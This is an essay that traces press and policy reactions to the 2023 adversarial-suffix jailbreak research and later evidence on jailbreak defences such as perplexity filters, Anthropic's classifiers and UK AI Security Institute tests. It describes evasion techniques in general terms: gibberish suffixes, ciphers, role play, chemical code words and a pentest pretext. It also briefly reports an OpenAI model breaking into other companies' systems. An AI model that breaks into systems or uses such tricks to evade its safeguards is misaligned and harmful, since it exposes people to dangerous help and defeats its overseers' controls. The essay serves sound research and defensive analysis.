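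The NCSC's pessimism more likely came from Willison than from the July reports, though they carried a very similar message about jailbreaks. Willison had already told MIT Technology Review in April that there were no good fixes, and Martin R had linked to Willison.

Both posts gave advice that was sensible whichever attack a company was worried about, and that didn't depend on getting the model to refuse. Martin R suggested putting ordinary software rules on top of the model to block damaging actions, even when somebody prompts it to take them. David C told organisations to design their systems so that they could tolerate the worst thing the model was able to do.

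Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* covered the NCSC's warning without mentioning the Carnegie Mellon attack, although the magazine had published an article on that attack earlier. The article also treated jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. But it noted that a chatbot operating on its own has little chance of doing harm, a point nearly all the July reports had missed.

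The NCSC's later post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, told developers to reduce the risk and impact of such attacks instead of hoping for a fix. It added that a language model might be the wrong tool for a system that could not tolerate the remaining risk. The Center for AI Safety had given similar advice in August 2023. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because security specialists often recommend keeping unreliable software away from anything important.

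### Carnegie Mellon in Washington

Carnegie Mellon had more reason than most to promote the paper to politicians, and it had access to them. Its AI specialists worked with Congress that summer, according to the university's *CMU's Summer of AI Experts on the Hill*. In September they gave policy briefings in Washington and at the UN General Assembly in New York, as the university reported in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Experts Brief Policymakers*.

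Ramayya Krishnan, dean of Carnegie Mellon University's college of information systems and public policy, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 12 September. In *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Krishnan (2023) asked Congress to set up a team that would respond quickly to newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems. The team would record each weakness, test models and tell companies and users about solutions.

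The July attack would have been a good example, because the researchers had to notify each company themselves. Krishnan's written testimony does not mention it, although two professors at his own university had discovered it. His model was the computer emergency response team that the US government set up at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s to deal with threats to ordinary computer systems.

He did cite other recent work, including a Forbes article from August, so he evidently had no objection to citing the press. He called the White House commitments an important step, along with the AI Incident Database and an August red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The organisers must have been planning that event well before the paper came out.

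Krishnan also linked to a June study on chatbots and pandemics, in which MIT and Harvard students with no scientific background spent an hour asking four chatbots, including GPT-4 and Bard, how somebody might cause a deadly outbreak. In October, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers* (2023) used the study to explain why the subject worried politicians. The British government also cited it that month.

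The students' exercise was much less rigorous than the jailbreak paper, but it concerned a danger that politicians already feared. At the hearing on 25 July, Blumenthal had spoken of AI creating "pandemic-grade viruses", and Amodei had said that AI might help many more people carry out a biological attack within two or three years unless developers put guardrails in place. The jailbreak paper was directly relevant to Amodei's warning because it showed that such guardrails could fail. Metz's example of a bomb tutorial did not make this connection clear, which may be one reason politicians found the story less useful.

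### Three citations in a paper for Bletchley

The UK government (2023) published a discussion paper on 25 October, a week before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government said the paper did not represent its policy, but officials had written it to inform the summit's discussions. It contains much better evidence of influence than the NCSC posts or Krishnan's testimony.

The UK government's *Frontier AI* cites Zou and colleagues three times, each time referring to the paper itself rather than a news report about it. It does cite newspaper articles elsewhere, including New York Times pieces on chatbots and disinformation and on the rivalry between Microsoft and Google.

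The wording is also closer to the research than to the coverage. Metz had written that "anyone" could break "any of the leading chatbots". The officials wrote that automatically constructed attacks "cause some systems to ignore their safeguards", and "some" is accurate because the results varied a lot between chatbots. They described safeguards against harmful requests as "not robust". Like the researchers, they grouped the weakness with similar ones in image recognition and other kinds of machine learning. They called the lack of robustness "still an unsolved problem", but didn't say that a fix was impossible.

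They were less careful about ordinary jailbreaks. They wrote that simple tricks, such as asking a model to begin by agreeing, are "often sufficient", and cited two other studies. But when Zou and colleagues tried that trick, it rarely worked on OpenAI's models and never worked on Claude or PaLM 2. Officials who relied on this claim would have thought the chatbots easier to break by hand than those tests suggest.

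One of the three citations is also oddly placed, as an example in a paragraph on supply-chain vulnerabilities. Somebody introduces these while a model is being built or distributed, for instance by corrupting its training data. A suffix attack changes only the text that goes into the model, so checking where the model and its data came from wouldn't stop it.

The officials had good access to expert advice. The panel that reviewed the paper included Arvind Narayanan, who had commented on the attack in Wired, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had testified alongside Amodei in July. With reviewers like these, the government didn't need press coverage to learn about the research, although the coverage may have led somebody to look at it sooner.

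### A quotation that changed owners

The clearest borrowing from the press is in a blog post on the website of the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching organisation. *Strings of Nonsense Convince AI Chatbots to Abandon Ethical Rules* quotes the researchers as saying that their attack underscored the "brittleness of the defenses" in AI systems. Those words came from Aviv Ovadya, an outside expert who spoke to Metz. The post presents his opinion as one of the researchers' own findings, and its writer had evidently read the Times or one of the outlets that copied it.

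The post also repeats Metz's concern about chatbots flooding the internet with false content and his claim that "anyone" could use the method. The writer strengthens that claim, saying that anyone could easily generate many of the strings.

This post meets the strictest test of influence but has little to do with policy. Its writer described an interesting piece of research and concluded that people should oversee AI tools, which most readers probably already thought.

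### Jailbreaks on Capitol Hill

Members of Congress later wanted to see for themselves how chatbots fail. About 100 lawmakers, congressional staff and others tried out several language models at a private event in January 2024, according to Axios' *Hackers bring AI security tests to Capitol Hill* (2024). One of the models was Llama 2, which Zou and colleagues had also attacked. At the time, lawmakers were drafting bills on security standards for AI models.

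In April 2026, researchers and students from a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha went to the Capitol to show members of Congress how dangerous "jailbroken" AI could be. Battafarano's *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on "Jailbroken" AI Risks* describes demonstrations of "uncensored" models without their safeguards. Here "jailbroken" apparently refers to the model itself, whereas in 2023 it usually meant that a user had used a prompt to trick a model that still had its safeguards.

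Neither event proves that the July coverage influenced its organisers. They could have got the idea from DEF CON, their own work or any of the jailbreaks that reporters had written about since DAN.

Politicians who react to a news story often say so, but no such statement about the July 2023 reports is known. In July 2026, by contrast, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for a hearing after reports that an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm* traced the news to an interview that a Modal Labs executive had given to Reuters. The comparison is a little unfair to the reporters of 2023, because a break-in with named victims gives a politician far more to respond to than an experiment does.

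### A new demand or another example

The coverage plausibly mattered more than the citations suggest. Congressional staff don't cite everything they read, and a leading newspaper had reported that four researchers could defeat protections that large companies had spent months on. That is a simple argument for letting outsiders test AI models, and it is easier to remember than anything in Amodei's testimony. If it persuaded a staff member who later helped draft a bill, there might be no written record of its influence.

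However, demand for outside testing already existed. Blumenthal and Amodei had both asked for it on 25 July, the companies had included red teaming in their commitments the week before, and the organisers of the DEF CON event were preparing for August. The documents better fit the view that the July attack played a smaller role, as another example for people who already wanted such tests. The British officials, who took it from the paper, used it this way.

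More evidence could change this judgement. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, the classification of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST, the UK AI Security Institute's test results of May 2024 and the International AI Safety Reports all deal with related questions. Ruling out press influence would require comparing their citations and wording with the July press coverage in the same way.

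### The Pew survey of summer 2023

The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,201 American adults from 31 July to 6 August 2023, starting four days after Metz's article, but the survey cannot show how the public reacted to the story. Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reported that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 38 percent in December 2022. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

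Pew's surveys do not show that the article caused the 14-point rise. Pew was comparing August with the previous December, and the jailbreak story was only a few days old when the August interviews began. Alec Tyson, an associate director of research at Pew, told TechNewsWorld that this was a notable shift "in the span of eight months". In those months people had also read about DAN, the release of GPT-4 and much else. Most of the rise could have happened by the spring, and the two surveys cannot show when it did.

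There is some evidence that Americans were already worried in July. Two days before the Times article, Blumenthal told the Senate hearing that the word he had heard "again and again and again" from people in Connecticut and around the country was "scary". This is one senator's impression, which is weaker evidence than a survey.

Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 47 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 58 percent of those who had heard a little. Concern had also risen slightly less in the first group since December, by 16 points instead of 19. If alarming reports were the main cause of concern, one might expect the opposite. The comparison is rough, because people who read a lot about AI may like technology more, and some people had moved between the groups in that time.

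Pew's published results also include no question about whether chatbots' safeguards work. The closest topic is privacy, where 53 percent said that AI did more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private. Earlier Pew research had found that most Americans were concerned about online privacy, so the jailbreak story isn't needed to explain that result, though TechRadar's warning that an attacker could "smash and grab" readers' information might have wrongly encouraged the opinion in a few of them.

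To measure the effect of the coverage, a pollster would have had to ask people shortly before 27 July whether they trusted chatbots' safeguards, ask them again in August, and find out who had seen the story. The Pew panel would have suited this well because its members answer surveys repeatedly, but nobody at Pew could have known in early July that the story was coming.

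## Whether later results bore out the claim that there was no fix

Readers of the July 2023 coverage could have concluded any of three things: that nobody could stop the strings the researchers had published, that nobody could stop new strings made by the same method, or that no chatbot would ever be safe from every jailbreak. Headlines such as Wired's did not make clear which was meant. Companies could easily block the published strings, although Kolter still had a very similar one working on GPT-3.5 in December. Testing the two broader claims required proper experiments.

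### Filters for gibberish

Five weeks after the paper came out, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues at the University of Maryland tried several standard defences against the suffix attack, most of them borrowed from image recognition (*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, 2023). They used the published method to build suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco together, then tested the suffixes on five small open-weight models.

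One of the defences was a filter that measures perplexity, which is how improbable a language model finds a piece of text. The model reads the prompt one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each token a probability based on everything before it. For a prompt of n tokens, the score is the average

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Ordinary English scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the few before it, while random typing scores high. Jain and colleagues set the filter's limit at the highest score among the plain forbidden requests in Zou's test set, so that only the suffix could trigger it. A stricter version scored ten tokens at a time, so that a short strange ending would stand out even after a long normal request.

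The simple filter caught every attack on four of the models and 99 percent on the fifth. The stricter one caught them all.

Zou and colleagues had predicted that attackers would learn to fool such detectors, so the Maryland team also tried to do that. They changed the search program to prefer probable text. Suffixes that nearly always passed the simple filter passed the stricter one only about 20 percent of the time, and when the researchers strengthened the preference any further, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. An attacker can change a colour in an image by a tiny amount, but no change from one word to another is that small. The text attack also needed 100,000 to a million times as much computing as a typical image attack. The history of failed image defences, the main reason for pessimism in July, was therefore a poorer guide to chatbots than it had seemed, at least with the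 search programs of 2023.

The stricter version of the filter flagged about 9 percent of harmless prompts, and Jain and colleagues said that no company could accept turning away one user in ten. They thought the filter would be more useful for sending suspicious prompts on for further checks.

The researchers also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model saw it, which usually destroyed the suffix. On Vicuna, this cut the attack success rate from 79 to 5 percent, the same as with no suffix. But paraphrasing harmless prompts lowered the quality of the answers by about 10 percent, and the researchers showed that an attacker with full knowledge of the paraphrasing model can make it repeat a suffix word for word.

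Adversarial training did worst. Zou and colleagues had left open whether it would work on chatbots. The Maryland team could not test it fully because the training would need a great many attack strings, and making just one can take hours on several processors, so the team used attacks written by people instead. The resulting models still complied with about 95 percent of the requests under attack, and a harsher version of the training produced models that just repeated themselves.

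### Transfer, and strings that read like English

The same experiments suggest that suffixes did not transfer between models as well as the July reports implied. On ChatGLM and MPT-Chat, two of the models not used to build them, they worked 4 and 12 percent of the time. Falcon, a third, complied with 78 percent of forbidden requests without a suffix, so its 70 percent rate with one is not good evidence of transfer. These were small models and the transfer figures were a by-product of the study, so they don't overturn the results on GPT-3.5, but they do show how much depended on which models an attacker happened to pair.

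Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* reports that in October 2023, Sicheng Zhu of the University of Maryland and colleagues found a way around the filter for gibberish. They computed strings that had a similar effect but consisted of intelligible text, so the strings passed perplexity tests. Since then, researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by tailoring attacks to them.

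On 6 September 2023, Aounon Kumar of Harvard and colleagues also published a defence with a guarantee. It systematically deletes tokens from a prompt and checks what remains. Eventually this removes the whole suffix and leaves the plain forbidden request, which the system can recognise. As Science News explained, the method is slow on long prompts and does not stop an attacker who rewrites the request itself. Within those limits, it stops the kind of attack that made the news. It was fair to report in July that there was "no known way" to prevent all such attacks, but by the autumn that claim needed a qualification about the computing time a defence would take.

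This is now mostly of historical interest because companies found it more practical to check the chatbot's answers. A suffix can work even if it looks like nonsense, but the attacker wants a readable answer, which a filter can check. Anthropic's researchers described such a filter in 2025 and listed the 2023 suffix attack among the methods it mitigates.

### Anthropic's filters of 2025

Sharma, Tong and colleagues built the filter as part of a system to protect Claude, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules defining each category. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

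A language model uses these rules to invent many requests and answers. The developers translate and paraphrase them, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the result. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if that likelihood gets too high. To deal with a new danger, the company can edit the rules and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude.

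Anthropic concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, rather than every jailbreak. A universal jailbreak gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field, and somebody making a chemical weapon would need correct help with many steps in a row. For an early version of the system, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to ten forbidden questions with one method. The 183 active participants together spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But this version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

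Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives figures for an improved version that covered chemical weapons. The researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks. Of these, 86 percent worked without the classifiers and 4.4 percent worked with them. With the classifiers, Claude refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests, or about 19 in the 5,000 conversations checked, which is too few to rule out chance. Running the system took 23.7 percent more computing.

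On its own, an October 2024 version of Claude let through 86 percent of these attacks, which suggests that Kolter's description of safety training as plaster over harmful knowledge was still about right. Claude 2 had resisted about 98 percent of the suffix attacks, but that doesn't mean the later version was weaker. Zou and colleagues had built those suffixes on other companies' models, whereas Anthropic chose its prompts because they worked.

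In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to break the system, this time with eight questions on chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got the system to answer all eight questions. Over the next two days four participants did, one of them with a method that Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. They used ciphers, role play and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals. These tricks were similar to those of the DAN period but took far longer to get right.

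The test was easier for attackers than real life in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be poisoner would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as it found them. But the scoring favored the company because it counted only universal jailbreaks. This disappointed Willison, since an attack that gets some of the answers would also show a worrying gap. His objection was fair, because readers of a press release could easily take "no universal jailbreak" to mean "no jailbreak", and participants in the earlier test had got some harmful information out of the system.

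### The 2026 version

Nearly a year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported how attackers had got past the first system. Sometimes they scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking text, such as a computer program, and asked the model to put them together. Sometimes they told the model to answer in code, calling chemical ingredients "food flavorings", so that the answer would look like a food recipe to a classifier that checked only the answer.

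An attacker who uses these tricks to get past the filter may end up with a much less competent assistant. When the researchers applied two of them to a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. Random guessing among the four options would average 25 percent. However, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find better tricks.

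The new system evaluates each answer together with the question. To save computation, it first runs a simple check, called a linear probe, which uses the numbers inside Claude as it writes to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. About 5.5 percent of exchanges look suspicious enough to go on to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

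| | First system (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Request and answer separately | Answer together with request, and Claude's internal state |
| Human test | About 3,700 hours (public test, February 2025) | About 1,736 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found in that test | One | None |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more; 0.073% of traffic in a later measurement | 0.05% of traffic |
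| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

Anthropic advertised an 87 percent drop in refusals, from the original 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues found that a newer build of the old design refused only 0.073 percent, and the drop from that figure was about a third. The saving in computing is more impressive, because a company is much more likely to leave a filter on if it needs almost no extra computing.

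The security figures also call for caution, since luck may account for part of the improvement. The testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate they had managed against the older design, they would have found about four. The result of such a test also depends partly on who takes it. According to a footnote, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version after the paid participants had failed to, though it took them a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic did not claim more than this evidence allows, and wrote that no AI system on the market has "perfectly robust defenses".

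### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. Institute staff try to break AI systems' safeguards, with the companies' cooperation, and by then had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested this way. The broadest version of the 2023 claim, that no jailbreak defence is complete, still held for all of them.

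But the institute also timed how long it took to make two leading systems, released six months apart, answer requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier one in ten minutes with a trick that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method, and the institute thought a novice would need far longer. It attributed the improvement partly to extra layers of protection such as Anthropic's classifiers.

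The improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given the same month, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and said that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were hardly any safer. In data from a public competition run with Gray Swan, the company that Fredrikson heads, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. According to the institute, the developer's effort on defence mattered most. That is hard to reconcile with the idea, common in 2023, that the weakness lay in the nature of the technology and that all companies were equally helpless.

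The pattern continued in 2026 with cyberattacks, a harder subject to filter because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The Decoder reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. Digital Watch noted in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that these included requests that involved several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version was effective.

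GPT-5.6 could also be jailbroken. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's safety document for the model says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI fixed those, but the institute expected more of the same kind. Kolter and his colleagues told Metz nearly the same thing about their strings in 2023.

### What an attack costs

In July 2026 the American non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which describes software that breaks known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombines them automatically and sends several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. To compare the models, FAR.AI estimated how many dollars an attacker with this software would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the requests in a dangerous field.

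Jailbreaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The software found no jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000.

It may seem odd that GPT-5.6 Sol held out when government experts had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6 before launch, some of the time within hours. The two tests measured different attackers. FAR.AI's software mostly recombines public tricks, the institute's staff invent new ones, and OpenAI had in the meantime fixed those the institute reported. FAR.AI says that its prices assume an attacker who makes little effort, and that on some models a skilled person found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. (It had also helped Anthropic test versions of its classifiers, so it was not a complete stranger to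 one of the winners.)

Every system the institute tested could still be broken, so in 2026, as in 2023, none could be called fixed. But the words "broken" and "fixed" don't distinguish a model that falls to a $24 attack from one that takes an expert most of a working day to break. That difference matters because a teenager or an impatient scammer will give up somewhere between ten minutes and seven hours. A better-organised attacker may not give up, but thousands of failed attempts leave a trail that the company can investigate.

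The time needed to find a jailbreak is an imperfect measure too. Finding one may take seven hours, but once somebody posts it online, everyone else can use it immediately until the company blocks it. The system that was broken in ten minutes was broken with a jailbreak that was already public. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore protects the public only if the company also fixes holes quickly, so the whack-a-mole approach that critics mocked in 2023 is a necessary part of the defence. The institute also argues that making jailbreaks harder to find is useful even if the effect is temporary, because strong defences on the best models delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

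The gains since 2023 have also come largely from filters, while the weakness Zou and colleagues exposed was in safety training. Safety training is harder because it has to change the behaviour of a model that must also be helpful on every other subject, and it has to keep working when a user rephrases a request again and again. A filter only has to recognise dangerous chemistry, and the user cannot talk to it directly. Claude could therefore still fail against 86 percent of Anthropic's hardest prompts while the filtered product stopped nearly all of them.

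The same division explains where protection is still weak. A filter for chemical weapons doesn't stop a model from writing bullying messages or fake news, and little besides safety training does. People who download an open-weight model can also leave the filter out, so the July 2023 finding still largely holds for them, though they no longer need a suffix.

### Later journalism

Science News returned to the suffix attack the winter after the original reports, in a long article that explained it better than any newspaper had. The article went through the search program's calculation step by step and reported that developers had since blocked the published strings. It also covered the perplexity filter and the October attack that got around it, showing that defences existed but that each had limits.

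The article keeps the earlier framing overall. It calls the contest "a game of whack-a-mole" and quotes the computer scientist Bo Li saying that "it's never possible to patch every hole". It says that the chatbots "readily" answered a forbidden request once they had the string, but gives no success rates, so it too leaves out Claude 2's resistance. It deals with harm better than most of the 2023 coverage, giving the example of an assistant that forwards its owner's private email because of instructions hidden in a document.

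Other outlets began to publish figures. In April 2024, Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported that 2,413 attempts to get past chatbots' guardrails with a prompt starting "You are a" had succeeded 9.8 percent of the time, though its headline didn't indicate that most of them failed. The Decoder, which had left out the success rates in 2023, reported the extra refusals and computing that came with Anthropic's classifiers when it covered them in 2025. That September, Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which ordinary persuasion techniques made a chatbot more likely to break its rules, and added that they worked less well on a larger model.

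The most measured coverage followed the AI Security Institute's report in December 2025. UKTN (2025) wrote that safeguards had improved, that every system was still vulnerable, and that the time needed to break one had risen roughly 40-fold. Computer Weekly also reported the rise, from minutes to several hours. The phrase "easy to jailbreak" leaves out this kind of detail. The balance came partly from the UK government's press release, which said that every system remained vulnerable but that "huge strides are being made". Computer Weekly used almost the same words. In 2023 the researchers' publicity and most news reports had left out the differences between chatbots, whereas in 2025 both the publicity and the reports included a measure of how hard systems were to break. Few outlets went further than the source in either year. Computer Weekly wrote that the improvement came "across multiple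 model generations", but the institute's figure compares just two systems on one subject.

Metz and Tiffany Hsu used little of this evidence when they returned to the topic for The New York Times in May 2026, though all of it was available. Their report, which The Star and The Irish Times (*Fooling AI with poetry*, 2026) also carried, calls many guardrails "more like suggestions than barriers". They write that when one loophole is closed, another opens, and that all the leading companies use the same basic techniques, which are "surprisingly easy to break". The report omits that an expert had needed seven hours for one system and ten minutes for another, and that protection depended heavily on the subject. It again opens with a bomb example, in which researchers in Italy "used poetic language to trick 31 AI systems" into explaining how a hidden bomb could do the most damage, but leaves out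 how often the poems worked on each system.

It does refine the 2023 report in some places. It separates training from monitoring, and it reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 on attacks that worked every time on chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek and more than 80 percent of the time on models from Google and OpenAI. It also describes a free tool called Heretic that strips the safety training out of open-weight models. One security executive said of this process, "you can just do it from your phone."

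The most original point in Metz and Hsu's article is that companies sometimes leave a loophole open on purpose. The security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if users told it they were testing the network's defences. Anthropic had known about this loophole for weeks without closing it. Metz and Hsu explain that closing it might also stop companies from testing their own networks. None of the 2023 reports had considered that a company might keep a guardrail weak because it had decided a stronger one would do more harm than good.

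The article never returns to the claim that its predecessor made famous. It includes "greedy coordinate gradient attacks" in a list of jailbreaks with imaginative names, without explaining that this is the technical name of the method Metz reported on in July 2023. It also quotes Fredrikson without mentioning that he helped invent the method.
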